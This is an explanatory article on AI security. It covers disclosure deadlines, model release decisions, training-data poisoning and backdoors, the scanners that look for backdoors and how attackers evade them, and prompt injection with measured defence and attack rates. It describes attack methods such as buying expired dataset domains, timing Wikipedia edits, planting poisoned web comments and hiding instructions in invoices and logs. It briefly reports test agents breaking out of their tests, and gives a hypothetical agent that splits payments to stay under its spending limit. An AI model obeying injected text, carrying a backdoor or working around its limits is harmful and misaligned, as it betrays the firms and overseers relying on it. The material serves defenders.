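# Securing AI systems and deciding when to release them

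## What is being secured, and why release timing is a security question

AI security is a branch of computer security that covers attacks on systems built around machine-learning models, attacks that people carry out using such models, and, increasingly, damage that a system does on its own while pursuing a task someone gave it. Much of its vocabulary comes from older software security, where researchers have long argued about how soon to make a newly discovered flaw public. AI developers now face a similar question about when to release whole models. A model that is good at finding flaws helps whoever has it, so when a developer releases it, and to whom, affects the security of software the developer didn't write.

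An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or an account. A firm might use an office agent that reads company e-mail, opens attached invoices and can pay them from the firm's bank account.

### The life of a software flaw

The agent opens PDF invoices with an ordinary third-party software library. Suppose the library has a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not permit. In this case, a specially crafted PDF makes the library run the sender's commands. The flaw is a zero-day as long as no patch exists, either because the library's makers don't know about it or because they haven't fixed it yet.

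Somebody discovers the flaw, perhaps by reading the code or by feeding the library millions of malformed files. An attacker who finds it writes an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability, and sends it to the firm disguised as an invoice. A well-meaning finder reports it to the library's makers. The makers triage the report, which means checking that the flaw is real, new and serious before anyone spends time on fixing it. Then they write a patch, test that it breaks nothing else, and release it. The firm still has to install the patch.

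The last step can take longer than the rest. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, the Google team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, distinguished two delays. The "patch gap" runs from the release of a fix to its installation by the user. The "upstream patch gap" comes earlier, when the maker of a component has a fix but the companies that build the component into their products have not yet passed it on. The library's makers might need a week and the vendor of the office agent two months, and the firm, which stays vulnerable until it installs the update, might then put that off until it has closed the quarter's accounts.

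Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, turned this race into a mathematical game. Their attacker has to detect the flaw and create an exploit, and can then strike in every remaining round. Their defender has to detect the flaw, create a patch, test it and ship it. Each side attempts one step per round, and an attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on how capable that side's AI model is. If every such attempt succeeded half the time (a number chosen here for easy arithmetic), a step would take two rounds on average. The attacker would be ready after about four rounds. The defender would ship after about seven, since shipping takes one round and always works. Most machines would still be open at that point, because the damage from a strike is

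d × (1 − c), where c = min(1, ρ × rounds since the patch shipped).

Here d is the damage when nobody has the patch, c is the share of machines that have it, and ρ is the share that installs it each round. With ρ at 0.1, half the machines are still exposed five rounds after the patch ships. The patch also gives the attacker a second way to find the flaw, because comparing the old and new versions of the program often shows where it was.

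This model assumes that the attacker has a shorter path and cares only about damage. Real attackers leave most flaws alone. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities have ever been exploited. But the firm cannot know in advance which flaws attackers will exploit.

### Coordinated disclosure and the ninety days

Someone who finds a security flaw and means no harm can publish it at once, which warns users and attackers together, or use coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately and publishing only after an agreed time. In the older form of coordinated disclosure, the maker chose the time. Project Zero's researchers worked that way for over a decade, and Google Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. So the team set a deadline of 90 days, after which it publishes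 the details even if no fix exists.

Ninety days became the industry's usual deadline. Landolt and colleagues trace the reasoning to an economic model by Arora and colleagues, in which the best deadline is long enough for the maker to write a patch but short enough to give it a reason to hurry. Nobody has to follow this convention. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), for instance, leaves the company's timelines open-ended by default.

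From 2021 to November 2026, Google Project Zero followed a *90+30 policy*. A maker had 90 days to patch a reported flaw, and if it did, Project Zero waited 30 days after the patch before publishing the details, so that users had time to install it. A patch on day 47, for example, led to publication on day 77. If there was no patch by day 90, Project Zero published the details that day, unless the maker could promise a patch within two more weeks. For flaws already under attack, the deadline was seven days. Makers mostly met the 90-day deadline. In July 2025, Project Zero counted 2,131 reports under that deadline, of which it had published 95 without a patch.

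Project Zero argued that publishing an unfixed flaw gives attackers little help, because a typical report describes only one link in the chain of flaws they need, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could usually have managed without the report. That argument was reasonable when building the rest took expert labour, but it is weaker now that language models do some of that labour.

The larger problem is that 90 days of secrecy protect users only if no attacker finds the same flaw in the meantime. Project Zero pointed out that nobody would need to hurry if only the maker and the finder knew of the flaw. Landolt and colleagues add that patching has to be faster than rediscovery, and that working backwards from a patch to an exploit has to take long enough for users to install the patch.

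Two estimates from 2017 of how often different people find the same flaw differ a good deal. RAND, an American think tank, studied a stockpile of zero-days and found, as CyberScoop reported, that others had discovered 0.87 percent of them after 90 days and about 5.7 percent after a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found a rate of 12.7 percent for their whole dataset and 21.9 percent for Android. In Android and Chrome, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. The two estimates are not quite comparable, because the 12.7 percent is not a 90-day rate. But even at 12.7 percent, about seven flaws in eight had only one known finder, and a finder could reasonably expect a flaw to stay secret for three months.

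By late 2026 those who had made that bet were abandoning it. Project Zero was finding several vulnerabilities a week in software where it once found a few a year, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). If one team's discoveries rise that steeply, other people with similar tools will find the same flaws more often. Project Zero also now assumes that attackers can turn a patch into an exploit instantly, though it admits this is an imperfect model. It has therefore dropped the extra 30 days, and its deadline falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is shortening its deadlines too.

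Shorter deadlines have critics. Makers told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws, and that a harsh deadline could lead them to fix the flaws it reports before more severe ones reported by others. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted by ITPro, expects maintainers to burn out and give up. The experience of GNOME, a project that makes desktop software for Linux, supports a shorter deadline. Linuxiac's *GNOME Cuts Security Disclosure Deadline From 90 to 30 Days* reports that GNOME's maintainers typically fixed a flaw within one to three weeks or missed the 90-day deadline altogether, so the later weeks of secrecy did little good. GNOME is only one project, and a chip maker with a dozen downstream customers will have a different experience.

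### Threat model, trust boundary, least privilege

Patching fixes known flaws, but security engineers also have to plan for undiscovered ones. They start with a threat model, which is a description of who might attack, by what means, and for what purpose. For the office agent, the obvious attacker is a fraudster who can only send e-mail and wants a payment to his own account. A disgruntled bookkeeper poses a different threat because she has a login and knows which invoices nobody reads. Writing a threat model also means deciding which attackers the firm will not try to stop. A small firm may conclude that it cannot stop a foreign intelligence service and spend its money on defending against the fraudster.

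A trust boundary is a line in a system where incoming data and requests should be checked before they are trusted or acted on. An arriving e-mail crosses one, because anybody can write anything in it. A payment order crosses another on its way to the bank, which verifies the sender before moving any money.

Least privilege means giving a program or an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The office agent needs access to the invoice mailbox but not the personnel files. It has to pay suppliers the firm already knows, so it does not need the power to add new ones. The firm can cap each payment at, say, 2,000 euros and let the bank credential expire every evening. These restrictions limit what the fraudster gets if he fools the agent, though they don't stop him from fooling it. They also make the agent less convenient, since a person has to do the tasks it lacks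 the access to do.

### What is different about a model

These ideas were worked out for software like the PDF library, which programmers wrote line by line. When it misbehaves, they can find the faulty line and replace it. A model's behaviour comes instead from a training process that adjusts its weights, which are billions of learned numbers, until the output fits a huge body of examples, most of which the developer has never read. If the agent pays a forged invoice, there is no faulty line to correct. The developer can train the model further or put a filter in front of it and then test the result, but the tests cover only the forgeries somebody thought of. Anyone who can slip material into the training data also has some influence over what the model does.

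A language model also receives instructions and data together. The developer's rules, the bookkeeper's request and the wording of the invoice arrive as one run of text. A well-built database program keeps commands apart from data, so a customer name that looks like a command does no harm. But if an invoice given to a language model includes a line about new bank details and a balance due today, the model may treat that line as an instruction. Security researchers call this failure prompt injection. It gives a fraudster who can only send e-mail a way to address the part of the system that holds the bank credential. It is hard to prevent with a check at the trust boundary, because that boundary lies within a single text.

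An AI agent may also act without a person approving each step. A clerk who reads an odd request can ask someone about it, but an agent that processes 200 invoices overnight, with a real credential and nobody approving each payment, can make the same mistake 200 times before anyone arrives in the morning.

The last difference is that a model can look for vulnerabilities in other people's software, which extends the security problem beyond the office agent. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had used its models to find and disclose 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and knew of patches for 629. Attackers can use the same ability without reporting what they find. Releasing such a model therefore speeds up the first steps of the race for both attackers and defenders, in every program they examine. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the disclosure decision has moved from the person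 who finds a flaw to the laboratory that releases the model.

### Hosted models and open weights

How far a developer can reverse a release depends on whether it gave users access to the model or the weights themselves. A hosted model stays on machines the developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can refuse some requests, close an account, replace the model with a new version or shut it down. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own hardware. The developer can publish a better version, but it cannot recall existing copies, and a skilled user can train the safeguards out of a copy.

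*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter for people who work on vulnerability disclosure, reported that the US government invoked export-control authority in June 2026 to withdraw a model with strong hacking abilities, three days after Anthropic had given vetted defenders access to it. A community newsletter is weak evidence for the details. Such an order makes technical sense for a hosted model, but if people had been able to download the weights, even an order on the first day would have come too late.

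Withdrawal has limits even for hosted models. Users keep any exploits they have already found, and a thief who has copied the weights keeps the model. The firm with the office agent may also value the ability to withdraw a model less than a security agency does, because nobody can remotely shut down the firm's bookkeeping if the model runs on its own machines.

### Two reasons to hold a system back

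Developers hold systems back because other people may misuse them. OpenAI gave this reason in 2019 for GPT-2, a text generator, and Anthropic gave it in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit zero-days largely by itself. Anthropic kept that model from the public but let about 50 partner organisations use it to secure their own software. Just Security warns that such a restriction only delays the threat, because competitors are likely to build similar models. It also warns that organisations have for years taken weeks to months to install available patches. How much the delay helps depends on whether organisations use it to install patches faster.

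Developers also hold systems back because a system may act in ways they cannot predict, even when nobody attacks or misuses it. Suppose the bookkeeper tells the office agent to clear all overdue invoices by Friday. The agent runs into its limit of 2,000 euros, so it splits a large invoice into ten small payments. This worry was hypothetical until 2026, when agents being tested at AI companies broke into systems outside their tests.

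Both reasons can apply to the same model, but they call for different measures. The developer can reduce misuse by choosing who gets the system, for example by supplying it to people who defend software and refusing strangers. Choosing users does much less to control the system's own conduct, because an honest bookkeeper's agent will still split the invoice. For that, the developer needs time to test the system and tighter limits on what it can access. It needs those limits before the release date because its own staff work with the model before any customer does.

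## Training data as a way in

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker wants. Some poisoned behaviour shows all the time, as when a model comes to prefer one car maker to another. A backdoor is a behaviour that shows only when a trigger chosen by the attacker appears. The office agent might handle invoices correctly for a year, then skip its usual checks and approve the first one that carries a certain reference number. The firm's tests would miss this unless somebody tried that number. In prompt injection, the attacker's text has to reach the model while it is working, but poisoning can happen before the firm has bought the agent.

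### How planted material gets in

A language model is trained in several stages, and different people supply the data for each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous collection of text, most of it from the public web. Crawlers, programs that follow links and save pages, gather the web text. Other software then extracts the text from each page, drops pages that look low-quality or are in the wrong language, and removes duplicates.

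An attacker cannot choose which pages survive all this, but can plant text on a great many of them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments under other people's web pages. They posted nothing on live sites. Instead they inserted comments into copies of pages that a crawler had already saved, and ran the copies through the filters of an open dataset. About 3.4 percent of pages had a comment section, text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the inserted comments, and 5.5 percent of the remaining pages passed the filters:

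0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

Roughly one attempt in 750 succeeds, so getting 250 poisoned documents into the data would take about 190,000 attempts. Automated posting could make that many. Advertisements did not work because the crawler's software does not extract their text. The estimate depends on one set of filters, and websites' own spam defences could make the attacker's real success rate lower.

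Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example conversations, often with help from outside contractors, whom an attacker could join. Many developers also collect people's ratings of answers, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes how a small number of poisoned examples can corrupt the reward model's scores whenever a trigger phrase is present, after which the language model picks up the same flaw. If the ratings come from a product's users, an attacker may need only some user accounts to submit poisoned ratings.

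Most firms download a model from a shared repository rather than train one. Microsoft (2026) distinguishes two dangers in downloaded models. The model file can contain ordinary malware that runs as soon as a program loads it, and malware scanners can look for that. But a backdoor can also be in the weights, where there is no malicious code for such a scanner to find. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu et al., 2026) warns that either poisoned datasets or poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

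Someone who can edit the model file does not need to tamper with the training data. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, altered ten neurons in a model with eight billion parameters and set it to repair a server. The agent worked normally for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the agent issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

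### Sixty dollars for a slice of a dataset

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on ten image datasets. For reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of these datasets published only lists of web addresses with captions or labels. Users had to download the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years later, when some of the domain names had expired and were for sale. For 60 dollars, an attacker could have bought enough of them to control 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures. In a simulation on their own machines, Carlini and colleagues found that replacing 1,000 pictures made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60 percent of the time.

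Attackers could also have poisoned training data through Wikipedia. Its editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but training datasets use periodic snapshots of the site, which copied articles in a predictable order. A malicious edit made just before an article was copied would stay in the snapshot even after editors removed it from the site. The researchers made no such edits, but estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They also searched two image datasets for signs that somebody had already bought domains to poison them, and found none.

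After the researchers notified the maintainers, six of the image datasets began to publish cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it no longer matches if the file changes. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared have no hashes. Enforcing hashes also shrinks a dataset. Of 2.9 million pictures from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A strict downloader would discard the other 1.8 million, although many had probably changed for innocent reasons such as resizing.

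### How training makes a backdoor

At each training step, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual text more probable. Suppose a few hundred documents contain an odd word followed by gibberish. Training on each one shifts the weights slightly towards producing gibberish after that word. The other documents don't contain the word, so they do little to reverse the change, but they keep training the model to write normally everywhere else, which is why it appears to work properly.

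If this account is right, adding more clean text should not dilute the poison much. But earlier studies measured poison as a percentage of the data, commonly 0.1 percent, which suggested that larger models were safer because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

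Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

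The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made 420,000. The main runs used about 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives these shares:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
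| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

For the largest model, the older assumption overstated the attacker's work about 600 times.

Gibberish was a convenient choice because researchers can measure it straight after pretraining. It is also easy to teach, since the model only has to stop making sense. Anthropic describes the planted behaviours as "low-stakes", and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model smuggle out data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product.

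Another of their experiments did involve a dangerous behaviour. They fine-tuned a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. But this attack requires getting access to the fine-tuning data, which is harder than putting text on the public web.

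### From gibberish to commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor behaviour they planted was to fetch a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can change that script at any time, so a single memorised command allows many different attacks.

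A string of rare characters triggered one version of the backdoor, and the attacker has to place that string where the agent will read it. Ordinary file paths containing a certain company's name triggered the other, and these can appear in the victim's own request. With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, the largest agent issued the malicious command on 92.7 percent of test prompts with the file-path trigger and 10.5 percent with the rare string. A prompt counted as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues defend this generous measure by arguing that an agent in use meets its trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

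The smallest dose tested was 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in the gibberish study. At that dose the agent issued the command on 1.4 percent of prompts. The comparison is rough, since the gibberish models never went through fine-tuning, but it suggests that a useful attack needs far more than 250 documents. The 0.1 percent dose was 200 times larger, or about half a million documents. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues found for comments, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to plant that many. They might do better with their own websites. The low-dose runs used only the rare string, so 1.4 percent may not be the limit for the more effective file-path trigger.

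The evidence on model size is mixed. The command backdoor worked on 13.1 percent of prompts in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and on 92.7 percent in one with 4 billion. When Graf and colleagues planted opinions instead, such as a preference for Citroën over Renault, fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. In their largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, the lean towards the planted side fell from 19 percentage points after pretraining to 2.6 after fine-tuning. All these models are small by commercial standards.

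Some people already want to influence models through the web, in ways that don't require a secret trigger. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and accounts that tries to get chatbots to repeat propaganda. Popular chatbots cite its sites, though that could come from live web searches as well as from training. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to make the models useless.

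### Defending the data

A provenance record lists where each piece of data came from, when, and ideally who could have changed it. With these records, a developer can give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare two copies of a page and treat newly added comments with suspicion, as Graf and colleagues propose. After an attack, the developer can also trace everything else that came from the same source. The records do little against a reputable source that has changed hands, such as an expired domain. Carlini and colleagues concede that any list of trusted domains on the open web is ad hoc.

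A hash can reveal changes made after it was recorded, but not problems that were already there. For a downloaded model, a matching hash shows that the file is the one its publisher released, so checking it would expose later tampering with the model's neurons. It doesn't show whether the publisher trained on clean data. Wikipedia needs a different remedy because the bad edit is in the official snapshot. Carlini and colleagues calculated that editors catch 50 percent of malicious edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so holding a snapshot for a day before release would keep most of them out.

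Filtering is less effective than it looks. In the comment study, the filters discarded 94.5 percent of the pages where planted text had survived extraction, but also 92.8 percent of pages with ordinary comments. They were removing low-quality pages and had no particular ability to recognise poison. A developer can add filters for strange symbols or for text that imitates a chat transcript, but Hu and colleagues found that documents in ordinary prose made a stronger backdoor than imitation transcripts did. A filter also has to catch nearly everything. If 5,000 poisoned documents reach a filter that stops 90 percent of them, 500 remain, twice as many as the gibberish backdoor needed.

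Deduplication removes repeated copies, so it stops an attacker who posts the same page thousands of times. It made no difference in the comment study, where it compared whole pages and each comment was on a different page. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

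### Looking for a trigger nobody has told you about

Later safety training may not remove a backdoor that poisoned data has planted. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor that switched the model's language to German faded slowly as they continued pretraining on clean text. But the file-path backdoor triggered on 92.0 percent of prompts after the first stage of clean fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after the second and 92.7 percent after the third. Safety training corrects a model's behavior on the examples it is trained on, and those examples normally don't contain the trigger.

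Ordinary tests fail for the same reason. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean one. Trying every possible trigger is impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 sequences of three, and checking a million a second would take about 32 years. The tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared.

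A search for a trigger is much quicker if partly right guesses produce a warning signal, but guesses far from the trigger often don't. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports searches that kept whichever changes strengthened such a signal. They never recovered the trigger, because the signal was mostly flat until the guess resembled it. Letting the model write freely may not help either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes 512 samples from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, only one of which had anything to do with the backdoor.

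Microsoft built a scanner to detect backdoored models. These models tend to memorise their poisoned examples strongly, and prompting them with the chat format's special markers can make them output parts of those examples. The scanner then checks whether suspicious phrases hold the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of one often works nearly as well as the whole. The scanner needs the model's weights, so customers of a hosted model cannot use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

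Other kinds of poisoning can escape a trigger scanner. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran a publicly released scanner on 18 models whose bias appeared across a whole type of task, with no trigger phrase. The scanner extracted pieces of the biased content from all 18 and flagged none of the models, although it ranked the true trigger first on a model that had one. A trigger can also be spread over several messages, or be the act of fine-tuning itself, as *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes. Scanning incoming prompts is no substitute, because *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) found that prompt scanners caught almost no triggers made of ordinary words in models that handle both images and text.

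Attackers can adapt as well. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) identified part of the trigger from the weights alone for 14 of 14 backdoors on two small models. When an attacker kept the changes out of the weights that the method examines, the method failed on all 16 backdoors tested, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

A clean scan is therefore evidence only about the kinds of backdoor the scanner looks for. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run and to limit what it may do, because the attack has to end in an action whatever the trigger. The office agent cannot add new suppliers, so a backdoor could not make it pay a stranger's account, even if nobody found the trigger.

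## Text that is taken for an instruction

Prompt injection works even on a model trained on clean data. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into a chat window. Agents mostly face indirect injection, in which the text is in an e-mail, web page or file that the model reads for someone else.

### Whose text, whose authority

Suppose the firm lets the office agent answer suppliers who ask when they will be paid. One morning the bookkeeper tells it to deal with the new mail. The model then receives a single run of text written by several authors. The text includes the vendor's rules, the bookkeeper's request, and a list of unpaid invoices from the firm's records. The fraudster wrote the newest invoice, and in it he included an instruction to send the list of unpaid invoices to his address, made to look like a routine processing note.

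The fraudster has no login and no right to that list, but the agent can read it and send mail. If the model follows the note and writes the e-mail, the agent's software sends it with the firm's credentials. The mail server accepts it as an ordinary message from an authorised program, since nothing in it shows whose text prompted it. In effect, the fraudster has used the agent's authority. The firm's payment limits don't prevent this, because no payment takes place. He can then use the list to forge invoices with the right names and amounts.

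Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* reports a real case of the same kind, as told by Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point. A company used AI agents to read its security logs. Attackers put an instruction in a free-text field of their web requests, and the logs recorded it. The agent reading the logs stopped logging traffic from the attackers' address, and a later message told it to go back to normal. This is a vendor's anecdote about an unnamed company, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common such attacks are.

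An agent's own tools can also contain hostile text. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* describes a survey of open-source components by Ox Security, another vendor. The survey included MCP servers, which are programs that connect agents to outside tools and data. Of the servers Ox Security flagged as suspicious, 22 percent contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, which means hostile instructions in a tool an agent uses.

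### Why databases could be fixed

Databases once had a similar problem with an attack called SQL injection. Suppose the firm's bookkeeping program looks up suppliers using SQL, the standard language for database queries. A careless programmer builds each query by pasting the name from the invoice into a line of SQL. If the name contains SQL, the database runs that too, and a stranger can read or change the firm's records.

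The remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately. The database can compare that name with other names but can never run it as a command, whatever the name contains.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that comparing the two attacks misleads people who know web security. A language model has no separate place for commands, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. Developers can make attacks harder by putting tags around outside text or by training the model to give the owner's instructions priority. But the tags are tokens too, and how reliably the model follows them depends on its training. David C therefore thinks developers may never fix prompt injection as thoroughly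 as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. OpenAI made a similar admission that month, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

David C prefers to describe the problem as a confused deputy, an older term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises firms to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and to avoid using a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

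Anthropic points out that a single text on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it. Human clerks can be fooled too, and firms manage to live with invoice fraud, but a trick that works on one clerk may fail on the next.

### One percent, a hundred times

Without an enforced boundary, security depends on how often an attack works and how many times the attacker can try. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then each fails with probability 1 − p, all of k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

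P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each try has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6 percent in ten tries and about 63 percent in 100. The fraudster can send 100 invoices in an afternoon at almost no cost.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is seldom true. Some situations are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, one agent in 100 falls for every attack and the other 99 fall for none. A single attempt on a randomly chosen agent then has a 1 percent chance of success, and 100 attempts on that agent still have only a 1 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Measured results lie between this case and the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time in a benchmark by the security firm Gray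 Swan. At that rate, the formula predicts 38 percent success after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent.

Independence can also fail in a way that helps the attacker. If he sees how the agent responded, he can improve the next attempt, so p rises as he goes. The defender can also learn from failed attempts. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker usually has to refine his method and the early attempts may reveal him. A firm that blocks him after five tries reduces k, whatever p is.

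### Defences against an attacker who adapts

A developer who wants to measure p has to choose which attacks to try, and that choice can decide the result. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve published defences. Ten dealt with prompt injection and two mainly with jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers out of the model. The defences' inventors had typically tested them against a fixed list of known attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs not adjusted to the defence. Most had reported attack success rates near zero.

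Some of the defences add wording to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Others train the model on examples of attacks, or put a smaller model in front of it to detect injections. Two rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. One of these, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls anyway, MELON treats those calls as caused by the untrusted text.

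Nasr and colleagues let the attacker learn from each attempt. Their search program used one language model to write candidate injections and a second to score how close each came to working. The first model then used the scores and the agent's responses to write better injections, for up to 800 tries. The researchers also trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning and ran a contest with more than 500 participants. Most of the twelve defences failed against more than 90 percent of the adaptive attacks. The search program succeeded in 69 percent of the 29 scenarios that both it and people attempted, and at least one person succeeded in every one.

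The following results come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, with the same model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) behind each defence:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks off parts of the text) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
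| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON (second run) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard and MELON would have scored perfectly in a test with the fixed attack. PIGuard held up best against the search, but the agent it protected finished barely half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended one. Detectors have this tradeoff because a good injection looks like normal business text, so a detector strict enough to catch it also blocks legitimate documents.

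Training on known attacks did no better. Fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2 percent of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, but the adaptive search succeeded 96 percent of the time. Training on more attacks may not help either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that doing so left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks can consist of one attack repeated many times.

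The tests were harsh because the search program could watch the agent's output and read the detectors' confidence scores, while a fraudster who mails invoices sees very little of what happens to them. Results also depended on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, success rates ranged from 47 to 81 percent, although Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would raise them. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

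### Success rates in 2026

Developers have since started testing with stronger attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that Gray Swan held with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

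The 0.5 percent is about a tenth of the 4.7 percent that Gray Swan's benchmark found for the same model. The competition counted every attempt, including those by beginners, whereas the benchmark used strong attacks, so a success rate means little unless one knows who was attacking. Successes in the competition also grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of successful attacks. The attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, which suggests that the weakness is common to how developers train models to follow instructions.

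The most detailed figures for later models come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with each release. VentureBeat notes that the card for Claude Opus 4.8, unlike other developers' cards, gave separate results for each setting, such as coding or browsing. The table combines results from the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 with figures VentureBeat took from the February card for Claude Opus 4.6. Probes are detectors that check what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

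| Model and setting | Success per attempt | Success with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8, competition attacks | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, competition attacks | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, competition attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, no safeguards | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios within 200 |
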